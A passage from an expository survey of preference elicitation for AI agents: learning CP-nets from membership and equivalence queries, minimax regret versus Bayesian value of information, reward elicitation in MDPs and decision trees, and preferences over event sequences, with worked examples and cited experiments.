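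The compact tables that Goldsmith and colleagues allow, with formulas as conditions, are harder to learn. Koriche and Zanuttini prove that if such a table may leave some cases unranked, learning it is at least as hard as learning a formula in disjunctive normal form (an "or" of several "and"s) from the same types of question. When they wrote in 2010, it was a long-standing open problem whether any algorithm could learn such formulas efficiently from those questions.

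Learning theorists use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension to judge whether another algorithm could need far fewer questions. For CP-nets, it is the largest number of swaps for which every possible combination of answers fits some net. If the VC dimension is d, any method needs at least about 0.42 × d membership and equivalence queries for some users.

Alanazi and colleagues prove that the VC dimension is exactly 2^n − 1 for acyclic nets with n yes/no attributes and no limit on parents. With three attributes, the largest net has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 rows. The preference in each row can be set either way, so seven swaps, one for each row, can have any combination of answers. No eight swaps can, because if we draw the eight outcomes as points and the swaps as lines between them, any eight lines contain a loop. Some combination of answers would then make each outcome on the loop better than the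 next, and so better than itself, which no acyclic net allows.

For twenty attributes, the VC dimension is 1,048,575, so learning takes at least 435,000 queries, even with both types of query. CP-nets therefore keep the number of queries small only when each attribute has few parents. With at most three parents per attribute, the VC dimension is at least 143 and the lower limit is about 60 queries, compared with 468 for Koriche and Zanuttini's algorithm.

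Koriche and Zanuttini published a lower bound on the VC dimension to show that their algorithm was close to optimal. Alanazi and colleagues found that this bound is wrong when attributes can have many parents. With seven or more attributes, it can exceed 2^n − 1, the maximum possible value. Koriche and Zanuttini seem to have assumed that too many attributes can have the maximum number of parents at once. In an acyclic net, some attribute has no parents, another has at most one, and so on. The algorithm still works, and its query bounds still hold. With the corrected lower bound, the algorithm uses at most a constant multiple of the minimum number of queries, plus about e log₂ n.

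### Why corrections alone are not enough

Koriche and Zanuttini prove that no agent can learn every acyclic net from a polynomial number of corrections if it only watches its user and never asks her questions. This holds even if all the corrections are swaps. In their proof, they use Angluin's approximate fingerprints technique and imagine a user who tells the truth but always picks the least helpful counterexample.

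A traveller might choose among trips described by 1,024 yes/no attributes, one of which is whether she travels in comfort class or economy. She prefers comfort if ten particular attributes are all true, and economy otherwise. The agent has to find those ten among the other 1,023, and there are about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose them.

If the agent's net has no condition under which she prefers comfort, she can point to the trip on which every attribute is true. Everyone with preferences of this type prefers comfort there, so the agent can't rule out any possibilities. If the net does have such a condition, she can pick a trip that meets it but has only, say, twenty true attributes, and reply that she doesn't prefer comfort there. This rules out only the 184,756 cases in which all ten of her attributes are among those twenty, less than one in a billion billion of the total. The agent can't avoid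 this by using longer conditions, since a table for more than twenty attributes would have over two million rows.

No method based only on watching the user's corrections can guarantee to learn the net from a reasonable number of them. This is a worst-case result, and real users don't choose their corrections to be unhelpful. If the agent can ask its own questions, it needs at most ten to find each of the ten attributes.

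Learning from random comparisons is also hard, even for agents that need only be approximately right with high probability. Alanazi and colleagues report a 2009 result by Yannis Dimopoulos, Loizos Michael and Fryni Athienitou that checking whether a net agrees with a set of observed comparisons is NP-hard, even when each attribute has at most two parents and the outcomes in each pair differ in at most two attributes. Under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, this means no efficient method can learn such nets from arbitrary random comparisons. If all the comparisons are swaps, Dimopoulos and colleagues' method can learn nets with at most k parents per attribute in time that grows as n^k.

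### Learning from comparisons alone

Since users can't answer equivalence queries directly, Alanazi and colleagues drop them and use only membership queries. Their simplest method assumes that each attribute has at most one parent and that the user can rank every swap. The agent asks about each yes/no attribute twice, and flips all the other attributes the second time. If the answers agree, the attribute has no parent, because a parent would have changed value and reversed the preference. If they differ, the agent finds the parent by binary search.

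For the traveller in our trip example, this takes seven questions.

| Question | With | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Day or night? | Direct, comfort | Day |
| Day or night? | Indirect, economy | Day |
| Direct or indirect? | Day, comfort | Direct |
| Direct or indirect? | Night, economy | Direct |
| Comfort or economy? | Day, direct | Economy |
| Comfort or economy? | Night, indirect | Comfort |
| Comfort or economy? | Day, indirect | Economy |

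The last answer shows that stops make no difference to her choice of class, so time must be the parent. These seven answers give the agent the complete net, which orders 22 of the 28 pairs. For n attributes and e arrows, the method takes about 2n + e log₂ n questions. If the user may be unable to rank some swaps, the agent has to ask about each swap in both directions, which doubles the number of questions.

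The teaching dimension shows how close this is to the minimum. It is the number of swaps that a teacher who knows the user's net must show a student to rule out every other net in the class, when the teacher picks the most informative swaps and the net is the hardest one to teach. An agent that has to learn the net by asking can't guarantee to use fewer questions. If each attribute has at most one parent, the teaching dimension is 2n, which is six for the trips, so seven questions are nearly optimal.

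The assumption about parents greatly reduces the number of swaps the teacher must show. Without it, Alanazi and colleagues calculate that the teacher would need ten of the twelve swaps for a three-attribute net with one arrow, like the trip net. The teacher would need only seven for a net with every possible arrow, because two contrasting answers are enough to prove that one attribute depends on another, while proving that an attribute depends on nothing means ruling out every combination of parents. In the worst case, the teacher must show all n × 2^(n−1) swaps for n attributes, or about 10.5 million for twenty attributes.

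If the agent knows that no attribute has more than k parents, it can use a short list of test situations in which any k attributes take every combination of values. With four attributes and at most two parents each, the agent can test each attribute in four situations instead of all eight combinations of the other three. When the answers for an attribute differ, the agent finds a parent by binary search, groups the answers by that parent's value, and checks whether they still differ within a group. For a fixed k, the total number of questions grows roughly as n log n, where n is the number of attributes.

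This is still more than the logarithmic growth of Koriche and Zanuttini's algorithm, and Alanazi and colleagues show that no method can avoid the difference. If a user has no preferences about any of 1,000 attributes, an agent that can make equivalence queries can propose an empty net, and she will confirm it. An agent limited to comparing swaps has to check every attribute in both directions, which takes at least 2,000 questions, even if it knows that the net has no arrows.

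### Settling for most of the order

*Learning CP-net Preferences Online from User Queries*, by Guerin, Allen and Goldsmith, gives up the guarantee of finding the exact net. Its algorithm first asks for a general preference about each attribute, such as whether the user usually prefers red or gold guitars. It then asks her to compare random pairs of outcomes, which may differ in many attributes. For each attribute, it looks for a small set of parents that explains the answers so far, and accepts a set once there are enough relevant comparisons. If no set qualifies, it keeps the general preference.

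The experiments tested the algorithm on simulated users whose answers came from randomly generated CP-nets, and measured how well the learned net predicted the original net's preferences on other pairs. The table gives averages over 30 trials for nets with about as many arrows as attributes. "Undecided" means the learned net gave no preference where the original had one.

| Attributes | Comparisons required per attribute | Agrees | Disagrees | Undecided |
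|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| 6 | 20 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| 8 | 10 | 77% | 3% | 20% |
| 8 | 20 | 75% | 2% | 23% |
| 12 | 10 | 65% | 2% | 34% |
| 12 | 20 | 42% | 1% | 58% |

The learned nets were rarely wrong, but larger ones often gave no answer. This is partly because Guerin and colleagues used a quick test instead of a full search for improving flips, and the quick test leaves more pairs undecided as the number of attributes grows. Between 8 and 14 comparisons per attribute usually worked best. Requiring more sometimes made the results worse, which Guerin and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

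The limit on parents also affects agreement. For dense nets with seven attributes and up to five parents each, agreement fell from 90% to 70% when the algorithm allowed only four parents. Guerin and colleagues conjecture that most human preferences depend on three to five other attributes, but their simulations can't show whether that is true.

### Asking what things are worth

A value query gives the agent more information than a comparison, since the values of two outcomes settle the comparison between them. For some kinds of preferences, the agent can learn the whole order and the size of every difference from value queries alone. Zinkevich, Blum and Sandholm, in *On Polynomial-Time Preference Elicitation with Value Queries*, study users who put a value on bundles of items, such as flights and hotel rooms. A bundle is an outcome in which each item is either present or absent, so n items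 make 2^n bundles.

One approach assumes that the user's values are described by a read-once formula, in which each item appears only once. The formula combines items with three operations. SUM adds values, MAX keeps only the highest, and ALL adds them but gives zero if any part is missing. One example is ALL(2x₁, MAX(10x₂, 4x₃)). If x₁ is a flight and x₂ and x₃ are two hotels at the destination, the flight and the better hotel are worth 12 together, and the flight and the other hotel are worth 6. The two hotels are worth nothing without the flight.

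If the formula contains only SUM and MAX, the agent asks for the value of each item and each pair. Two hotels worth 10 and 4 separately but only 10 together must be combined by a MAX, while two items whose values add up must be combined by a SUM. To reconstruct the formula, the agent draws a line between every two items combined by a MAX. If the lines connect all the items, directly or through others, the outermost operation is MAX. Otherwise it is SUM, and each connected group is a separate part of the formula. When the outermost operation is MAX, the agent finds the parts by connecting the items combined by a SUM instead. It then repeats the procedure inside each part.

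For twenty items, this takes 20 + 190 = 210 questions, although there are over a million bundles. With ALL, the number still grows only as n². The agent first treats each value as either zero or positive, which turns the formula into one with only "and" and "or". It then learns that formula with an existing method. But if items can appear even twice, learning from value queries alone may take exponentially many, as Angluin proved.

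Alanazi and colleagues note that value queries may be harder to answer than comparisons because they require numbers. Auctions also have a different aim, which Blum, Jackson and colleagues (2004) describe in *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* as finding a good way to divide the goods rather than learning each bidder's preferences completely.

### What if the user's order is not a CP-net?

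All the bounds for CP-nets assume that some acyclic net describes the user's preferences exactly. Even with only two yes/no attributes, no acyclic net fits eight of the 24 strict rankings of the four outcomes. In those eight, the best two outcomes differ in both attributes, as they do for the diner who wants red wine with meat or white wine with fish. Two attributes that have to match are enough to produce such a ranking, though this doesn't mean that a third of users have one, because people's preferences aren't random rankings.

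An agent using the two-question method on the diner would find that wine depends on food and food on wine, and could tell from this cycle that the assumption was false. Koriche and Zanuttini warn that the facts their proofs rely on fail for nets with cycles, even if the preferences are consistent, and they leave open how to learn such nets.

An agent that asks only about swaps can't detect some other failures. Suppose our traveller could rank all eight trips. She would give the same seven answers as before, so the agent would learn the same net, and her answers to any further questions about swaps would agree with it. The net would still leave six pairs unranked, though she has a preference about each. The agent could discover these preferences by asking about those pairs, but it couldn't add them to the net, because each row ranks only swaps.

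Guerin and colleagues wrote that they were still investigating whether CP-nets can model human preferences. The algorithms also assume that users answer correctly and consistently, which people often don't. Even for a user who fits these assumptions, learning the whole net may be unnecessary if she only wants to book one flight.

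## When does the agent know enough to stop asking and act?

An agent that has to book one flight can stop asking once it knows which one the traveller likes best. It can often stop sooner, when it knows that the flight it would book is at most slightly worse than the best one. To judge that, the agent needs at least a rough utility function, because an order doesn't show how large the differences between outcomes are.

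Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, point out that much of what an agent could ask doesn't affect its decision. It doesn't need the traveller's opinion of full flights, or exactly how much the traveller values a flight it already knows is worse than another. Past some point, finding a slightly better flight isn't worth asking more questions.

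### Options that could be best and options that must be

Suppose a traveller is choosing between three flights. She would lose her working day on the day flight, a night's sleep on the night flight, and some of each on the evening flight. The scores are invented, and higher is better.

| Flight | Sleep | Working time | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (day) | 1 | 0 | w |
| B (night) | 0 | 1 | 1 − w |
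| C (evening) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

This traveller gives sleep a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and working time a weight of 1 − w. The agent knows each flight's scores but not w. Flight A is best if w is at least 0.6, B is best if w is at most 0.4, and C is best in between.

An option is possibly optimal if it is at least as good as every other option under at least one utility function that the agent still considers possible. It is necessarily optimal if it is at least as good as every other option under all of those functions. *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition of possible optimality for utilities that are weighted averages, like the traveller's. At the start, all three flights are possibly optimal and none is necessarily optimal. If the agent learned that w was at least 0.6, A would become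 necessarily optimal, and the agent could book it without asking anything else.

Comparing options two at a time doesn't always reveal which ones can't be best. Suppose a fourth flight, D, scores 0.65 for sleep and 0.5 for working time. D is better than A for some values of w, better than B for others, and better than C if w is above about 0.67. But whenever D is better than C, A is better than D, so D is never the best of the four. An agent can check this with a linear program that searches for a weight at which D is at least as good as all the others.

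The agent can safely discard such options if it will keep asking until it has found the best one. If it might have to stop earlier, it could throw away a good compromise. Suppose C scored 0.45 on both counts. It would never be best, because at least one of A and B is always worth 0.5 or more. But an agent that had to book without asking anything might still choose C, since whichever of A or B it picked instead could turn out to be worth nothing to her.

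### Limiting the worst-case loss

Minimax regret is a way to choose when no option is necessarily optimal. The regret of an option is the utility the user loses by getting it and not the best one. Since the agent doesn't know her utility function, it calculates the largest regret that each option could have, and picks the option for which this is smallest. If U is the set of utility functions that fit everything the agent knows, then

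MR(x, U) = max over u in U, and over all options y, of u(y) − u(x)

MMR(U) = min over all options x of MR(x, U)

MR is the maximum regret of option x, and MMR is the minimax regret. If the agent picks the option that achieves MMR, the user loses at most MMR, whichever function in U is hers.

For the three flights, the agent first considers every w from 0 to 1. If it books A and w is 0, the traveller gets a flight worth 0 when she could have had B, worth 1. She would lose just as much with B if w is 1. With C, the most she can lose is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The agent would therefore book C, with a regret of 0.4.

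The agent now asks the user, "A or B?" If she says A, then w must be at least 0.5. The worst case for A is now w = 0.5, where A is worth 0.5 and C is worth 0.6, so the regret is 0.1. If she says B, the same calculation applies to B.

| What the agent knows | Maximum regret of A | Of B | Of C | It books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: w is from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | C |
| She prefers A to B: w is from 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 | A |
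| She prefers B to A: w is from 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | B |

One question cuts the regret from 0.4 to 0.1, whatever she answers. If the agent tolerates a loss of 0.1, it can stop asking. Otherwise, it can ask her to compare the flight she chose with C, and either answer will leave one flight necessarily optimal.

A more cautious rule, maximin, picks the option with the highest utility in the worst case. It also selects C at first, and still does after the traveller says that she prefers A to B, because A could be worth as little as 0.5 and C is always worth 0.6. This choice could lose her 0.4 in utility.

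Besides asking the user to compare options, an agent can constrain U by asking a standard gamble question, such as "Would you rather have the evening flight for certain, or a 60% chance of the best possible flight and a 40% chance of the worst?" If the best flight has utility 1 and the worst 0, the gamble is worth 0.6, so her answer shows whether the evening flight is worth more or less than 0.6. Researchers call a question of the form "Is this worth at least b?" a bound query.

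One strategy for choosing questions is to ask about whatever the agent knows least about. Boutilier and colleagues call this "halve largest gap", since each answer halves the widest range of possible values. It has the best theoretical guarantee of the strategies they tried, but in simulations it did much worse than their "current solution" strategy, in which the agent asks only about the option it would pick now and the one that would make this choice look worst. In the flight example, an agent using the current solution strategy would ask "A or C?" or "B or C?" However, "A or B?" would be a better question because it never leaves more than 0.1 regret, whereas "A or C?" leaves 0.2 if the traveller says that she prefers C.

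### What a question is worth

A Bayesian agent starts with a belief about the user's utility function, in the form of a probability distribution, and updates it after each answer. When it acts, it picks the option with the highest expected utility. The expected value of information of a question is how much better it expects to do by asking before it acts:

EVOI(q) = Σ over answers r of P(r) × (expected utility of the best option after r) − (expected utility of the best option now)

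Suppose the agent considers all values of w equally likely. A and B then each have an expected utility of 0.5, so the agent would book C, which has a utility of 0.6. If it asks "A or B?" and the traveller says A, w lies between 0.5 and 1, so the expected utility of A rises to 0.75. By symmetry, B's would rise to 0.75 if she said B. Asking the question therefore raises the agent's expected utility by 0.75 − 0.6 = 0.15.

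The second question is worth much less. If the agent now asks "A or C?", there is an 80% chance that she says A, which would then be worth 0.8 on average, and a 20% chance that she says C, which would be worth 0.6. The average is 0.76, an improvement of only 0.01. If each question takes time and patience equivalent to a loss of 0.02, a Bayesian agent asks the first question and books A without asking the second. An agent that required regret below 0.1 would ask both.

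Viappiani and Boutilier found that if the agent can show the user a few options and let her pick one, the best set to show is also the best set to ask her about. This holds for both approaches under very general conditions. In the flight example, A and B are the best pair to recommend, and "A or B?" is also the most valuable question. If the traveller picks the better of the two, she can expect 0.75, compared with 0.68 for A and C.

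### Why one question at a time can be too few

An agent that values each question on its own can stop asking too early. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example with seven outcomes. Six form a circle, and the user likes two neighbouring ones, each worth between 0.9 and 1, and dislikes the other four, each worth at most 0.1. The agent doesn't know which pair she likes. For each pair, it has an action that produces either outcome with equal probability. It also has a safe action that always leads to the seventh outcome, worth about 0.75.

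If the agent asks about one outcome and learns that the user likes it, two pairs are still possible. Its best gamble then has an even chance of being the right pair, worth about 0.95, or of containing only one outcome she likes, worth about 0.5. The average is 0.725, still below the safe action's 0.75. If she says no, four pairs are possible and the gambles have a lower expected utility. No single answer changes the decision, so each question has an expected value of zero and the agent takes the safe action without asking anything. But two or three questions are enough to find the right pair. They raise the expected utility from 0.75 to about 0.95, before subtracting the example's penalty of 0.02 per question and ignoring the small chance of a wrong answer.

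Boutilier's solution is to plan the whole conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is an MDP in which the agent can't see the state directly and has to infer it from observations. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which doesn't change. The agent has two kinds of action. A question costs something and leads to an answer, which the agent uses to update its belief. A decision ends the conversation and gives the user the expected utility of the option chosen. The value V of a belief is the larger of two numbers:

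- the expected utility of the best option now
- the highest value, over all questions q, of γ × (expected V after the answer to q) − cost(q)

The agent should stop asking and act as soon as the expected value of acting now is at least as large as γ times the expected value V after one more answer. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Since V includes the value of any further questions, the agent can recognize that a series of questions is worthwhile even when none of them is useful alone.

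This rule is hard to compute because there are infinitely many possible utility functions, beliefs and gamble questions. Boutilier estimates the values in advance with simple quadratic functions, so the agent has little to calculate during the conversation. In a test with four outcomes and six decisions, the main part of the preparation took over three hours on a computer of the time, but choosing a question then took only a few hundredths of a second. The users were simulated, with a 3% chance of a wrong answer. The agent generally asked few questions, but it often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions because the estimated values were too rough.

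Many systems therefore look only one question ahead. Even then, according to *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2020), finding the question with the highest expected value takes too much computation when a recommender system has many items. The paper turns the search into a continuous problem, which standard machine-learning software can solve approximately.

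### Regret or expected value?

Minimax regret gives each user a guarantee. Once our traveller has chosen A over B, she can't lose more than 0.1, whatever her w is. A Bayesian agent can only promise a good result on average. If it believes nearly everyone has a w between 0.4 and 0.6, it will expect to gain little from asking and will book C, so a traveller with w = 1 will lose 0.4.

The guarantee can also make an agent too careful, because it doesn't account for how likely the worst case is. Flight A has a regret of 0.1 only if w is exactly 0.5. If all values from 0.5 to 1 are equally likely, the average regret is only 0.01. An agent using minimax regret might still ask several more questions to rule out the unlikely larger loss.

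Minimax regret needs no prior, but it needs limits on the user's possible utilities, which are also an assumption. The agent asks unnecessary questions if the limits are too wide, and the regret guarantee no longer holds if they exclude the user's real preferences.

A wrong answer has the same effect. Suppose a traveller with w = 0.9 says B by mistake. The agent concludes that w is at most 0.5 and books B, calculating that her regret is at most 0.1, when it is actually 0.8. A Bayesian agent that allows for mistakes would still assign some probability to higher values of w, so later answers could correct the error.

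Escamocher and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated users who answered one question in ten wrongly. Each user chose among 1,000 options, and the table gives averages over 100 users.

| Criteria | Questions asked (regret) | Best option found (regret) | Questions asked (Bayesian) | Best option found (Bayesian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 | 60% | 12.1 | 97% |
| 4 | 7.8 | 34% | 17.9 | 99% |
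| 5 | 11.9 | 34% | 26.5 | 97% |
| 6 | 16.7 | 28% | 35.9 | 100% |

The regret-based method asked fewer than half as many questions but usually missed the best option. The miss rate doesn't measure how much the users lost, since choosing the second-best of 1,000 options counts as a miss even if it is almost as good as the best.

The Bayesian method was about as fast as the regret-based one in this test, though Bayesian methods have a reputation for being slow. It took between 2.6 and 5.5 seconds per question, and the regret-based method took between 3.4 and 4.1. Escamocher and colleagues' own method was much faster, at about 0.04 seconds. It checks 4,000 randomly chosen sets of weights against the user's answers and stops when all the sets within two mistakes of the best fit favour the same option.

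### Acting over many steps with an unknown reward

In an MDP, the agent chooses a policy rather than a single option. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applies minimax regret to the case where the agent knows how its actions affect the world but not the reward for each action in each state.

Their method relies on the fact that the value of a policy is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. The weight of each reward is the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with later steps counting for less. If f and g are the lists of weights for two policies and r is the list of rewards, the policies are worth f·r and g·r. With R as the set of reward functions that fit the user's answers, the minimax regret is

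MMR(R) = min over f, max over r in R, max over g, of g·r − f·r

A system that helps people with dementia wash their hands might have only two policies to choose from (the numbers here are invented). The first gives four prompts on average and calls a caregiver one time in ten. The second gives one prompt on average and calls a caregiver half the time. The second policy saves three prompts but adds 0.4 calls, so it is better exactly when a call is less bad than 7.5 prompts. The agent can therefore choose by asking the user whether a call is worse than 7.5 prompts, without learning how bad either one is on its own.

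Real problems have too many policies to compare this way, and computing the minimax regret is NP-hard. When the agent looks for g, the policy in the formula that gives f its largest regret, it only has to search policies that are optimal for some possible reward function, because g must be one of them. But f may be a compromise that isn't optimal for any reward function. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Kim, 2012) presents a faster way to find all the policies that are optimal for some reward function. Its running time is proportional to the number of these policies, which can be very large.

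In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier's agent keeps only a small set of the policies that are optimal for some possible reward function. Each answer rules out some reward functions, and with them the policies that were optimal only for those functions. While the user thinks about the next question, the agent removes those policies and adds others where its approximation is worst. It stops asking when the regret, plus the possible error from using an incomplete set, is below a chosen limit.

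The agent asks bound queries, each about the reward for one action in one state. To choose which action and state to ask about, it multiplies the width of the range of possible rewards by how often its current policy would take that action in that state, and picks the pair with the largest product. This is the "current solution" strategy again, so the agent doesn't ask about situations it expects to avoid.

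Regan and Boutilier tested the method on a model of a system that guides someone with dementia through a 14-step task. The agent could give prompts of five strengths or call a caregiver, and 12 rewards were unknown. Between questions, it had ten seconds to update its set of policies, which contained less than 5% of those that were optimal for some reward function. With simulated answers, the agent needed about 12 questions to cut the regret to 20% of its initial level, and about 60 to find the optimal policy. With a fixed set, it needed almost 35 questions to reach 20%, and the regret stalled at about 18%.

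The test assumed that a caregiver could answer questions like "Is the reward for calling you at this step at least −3.2?", though Regan and Boutilier themselves describe putting exact numbers on such trade-offs as extremely difficult. *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) develops methods that reduce the work by assuming the reward is a sum of separate parts, such as one for delays and one for prompts. In Weng and Zanuttini's *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, the agent knows only the order of the individual rewards. While it works out its policy, it asks a tutor to compare sequences of rewards rather than give numbers.

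### Asking while planning in a decision tree

An agent can plan a series of choices with a decision tree, which branches at each choice and each chance event. Each path through the tree ends in an outcome, such as a profit. A policy has to cover every choice the agent might face, so the number of policies grows very fast with the tree's depth. A tree with 18 levels that alternates between two-way choices and two-way chance events has 2^511 policies, a number with 154 digits.

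*Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems* (Benabbou and Perny, 2017) presents an algorithm that avoids listing every plan. It starts with the last choices in the tree and works back to the first. At each choice, it discards the branches that can't be best and calculates the regret of the rest. If the regret is too high, it asks the user a question. Then it keeps one branch and moves on, so at every earlier choice it has to compare only one plan per branch.

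The algorithm asks standard gamble questions about single outcomes, because comparing two complete plans would be too difficult for the user. Each question is about the outcome whose utility is least certain, and the answer halves the range of possible values for that utility. If the user tolerates a total loss of δ and no path contains more than η choices, the algorithm keeps asking until the regret at each choice is at most δ/η. The losses along a path then can't add up to more than δ.

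In Benabbou and Perny's example, the tree has five choices and eight policies, and the agent needs to ask only one question, about one of the choices. It can decide the others without asking anything. At that choice, the first branch gives a profit of 5 with a probability of 55% and 16 otherwise. The second gives 19 with a probability of 95% and 3 otherwise. The second looks better, but a very cautious user might reject it because of the 5% chance of getting only 3. The agent asks the user whether she would rather have 5 for certain or an even chance of 0 or 20. She takes the gamble, so her utility for 5 is at most halfway between her utilities for 0 and 20, the worst and best outcomes. That is enough for the agent to choose the second branch.

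Benabbou and Perny also tested the algorithm on random trees with simulated users. They compared it with a two-stage method that first finds every possibly optimal policy and then asks questions to choose among them. The table gives averages over 30 trees, with a tolerated loss of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Levels in the tree | Policies | Questions and time, asking while planning | Questions and time, asking afterwards |
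|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32,768 | 12.1 questions, 0.15 seconds | 7.2 questions, 0.9 seconds |
| 12 | about 9 × 10¹⁸ | 19.7 questions, 1.2 seconds | 9.4 questions, 12 minutes |
| 18 | about 7 × 10¹⁵³ | 23.0 questions, 65 seconds | Not finished after 5 hours |

Asking while planning is much faster, but the user has to answer up to twice as many questions. The agent needs a lower regret at each choice than for the plan as a whole, and it may ask about a part of the tree its final plan never reaches. For small trees, the slower method may be better, since most users would rather wait a second than answer five more questions.

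Benabbou and Perny prove that the algorithm asks at most n⌈log₂(2n/δ)⌉ questions for a tree with n nodes. For a tree with 18 levels, this limit is over 12 million, but the simulated users answered 23. One reason for the gap is that the algorithm assumes a smooth utility curve with few parameters, so an answer about one profit also narrows the possible utilities of other profits.

### Questions that are easier after experience

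Regan and Boutilier's agent can ask all its questions before it acts, because the user's answers are equally good whenever it asks. But people often find it easier to judge something they have just experienced. *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems* (Perrault and Boutilier, 2019) mentions that home buyers visit ten homes on average, and that 80% of them know whether a home is right as soon as they step inside. Judging a home from a description would be much harder for them.

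In experiential elicitation, how hard a question is to answer and how accurate the answer is depend on the user's experience. Perrault and Boutilier assume that a question is easier if the situations it describes resemble the present or the recent past, and harder if they differ from each other in many ways. Questions about two nearly identical situations are also hard, because people can hardly tell them apart. Every question imposes a minimum burden because it interrupts the user.

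The agent can then no longer treat asking and acting as separate problems, because its actions determine which questions the user can answer well. Perrault and Boutilier prove that an agent that acts without asking can do arbitrarily worse than one that plans both together. Their proof uses a situation like this one, with numbers we have added. One of 100 places gives the user a reward of 10 per step, and the others give nothing. The agent doesn't know which place it is and can't see the reward. It can ask only at one special location, and reaching it reduces the agent's total reward by 20. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, an agent that never asks can expect a total of about 10. An agent that goes to the special location, asks, and then moves to the right place can expect about 960. The agent therefore has to plan the trip before it can ask anything.

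Perrault and Boutilier tested the idea on a system that controls heating and cooling while electricity prices change. It asks questions like "How much would you have to save for one degree more to be acceptable for the next hour?" The test used real weather and house data from Austin, Texas, but simulated users. Each user had a preferred indoor temperature, which could depend on the temperature outside.

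The system considered one question an hour for 1,000 hours. It used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the reward for each situation and how uncertain the estimate is. The table gives the average reward in dollars, after subtracting the cost of the questions. In the last column, each hour counts 1% less than the one before.

| Strategy | Questions | Total reward | Discounted reward |
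|---|---|---|---|
| Leave heating and cooling off | 0 | 514.2 | 57.3 |
| Ask every hour | 1,000 | 663.9 | 48.0 |
| Ask every hour, then stop after 200 questions | 200 | 861.0 | 55.0 |
| Ask only if the expected value exceeds the cost | about 180 | 892.1 | 64.6 |
| Know the preferences from the start | 0 | 1,248.4 | 124.6 |

The two strategies that asked roughly 200 questions differed mainly in when they asked them. After 100 hours, the one that weighed each question's value against the burden of asking it had asked only 44, while the other had asked 100. When early rewards counted for more, asking 200 questions at the start was worse than never turning on the heating or cooling.

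This experiment supports asking selectively, but it hardly tests whether the agent should create experiences to ask about them. The system considered only questions about the likely results of its two best actions, and valued each question on its own, so it would never have made the trip to the special location in the example above. Its questions cost $0.32 on average, compared with $0.35 for the system that asked every hour, so it saved money mostly by asking fewer questions rather than by waiting until they were easy to answer.

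In a second experiment, the simulated users went through 500 hours of winter, 500 of summer, and the same winter hours again. The system that stopped after a fixed number of questions did badly in summer because most of what it had learned was about winter. The selective system asked more questions when summer came, but not when winter returned, because it had already learned enough about the user's preferences in cold weather.

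## How can an agent learn an order over sequences of events?

The handwashing assistant and the heating system represent the user's preferences as a sum of rewards, one for each step. Such a sum can fail to capture a preference about the order in which things happen. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025) describes a robot bee that pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. Rain, a bird or an empty battery can stop it before it finishes. Its supervisor has four temporal goals, which are conditions on the whole sequence of events.

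| Goal | Example | Place in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Tulips first, then at least one other type | Tulips, daisies | Best |
| Two types, starting with daisies or orchids | Daisies, tulips | Middle |
| Only tulips | Tulips | Middle |
| Nothing, only daisies or only orchids | Daisies | Worst |

The supervisor can't rank the two middle goals against each other. She prefers that the robot pollinate tulips before daisies, but the same flowers end up pollinated either way, so an order over end states can't distinguish the two sequences. The agent needs an order over sequences, and it can't ask her about all of them. With three types of flower, there are 88,573 sequences of up to ten visits, and infinitely many if the length is unlimited.

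### When rewards for single steps fall short

In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025) study users whose preferences form a preorder over trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. They ask how well rewards that depend only on the current state, action and time step can represent such a preorder.

Suppose the robot makes exactly two visits, each to the tulips or the daisies, and returns to its hive in between. Its state records only its location, so once it is back at the hive, the state doesn't show which flowers it visited first. The supervisor prefers visiting tulips then daisies to visiting tulips twice, so daisies must earn more reward than tulips on the second visit. She also prefers visiting daisies then tulips to visiting daisies twice, so tulips must earn more than daisies on the second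 visit. No single reward function can meet both conditions, and using several at once, like the traveller's separate scores for sleep and working time, doesn't help, because each would have to give the two flowers equal reward on the second visit.

When no rewards fit the user's order exactly, Drago and colleagues find the closest approximation by fitting a utility for each trajectory and a reward for each step. The utilities must follow the user's order, with a minimum gap between neighbouring trajectories. The fit minimizes η, the sum of the squared differences between each trajectory's utility and its total reward. If η is zero, rewards can express the order. The table applies this method to the two visits, with a minimum gap of 0.1 and a supervisor who ranks tulips alone above daisies followed by tulips.

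| Visits, from best to worst | Utility | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tulips, daisies | 1 | 0.95 |
| Tulips, tulips | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Daisies, tulips | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Daisies, daisies | 0 | 0.05 |

These rewards ignore the second visit, so the robot might go to the tulips twice and lose 0.1. Drago and colleagues prove that the loss is at most 2√η for a total order, which is 0.2 here. But this bound is measured in the utilities the program picks, which are the easiest to fit. If the supervisor's real utilities were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, the same robot could lose a third of the whole scale.

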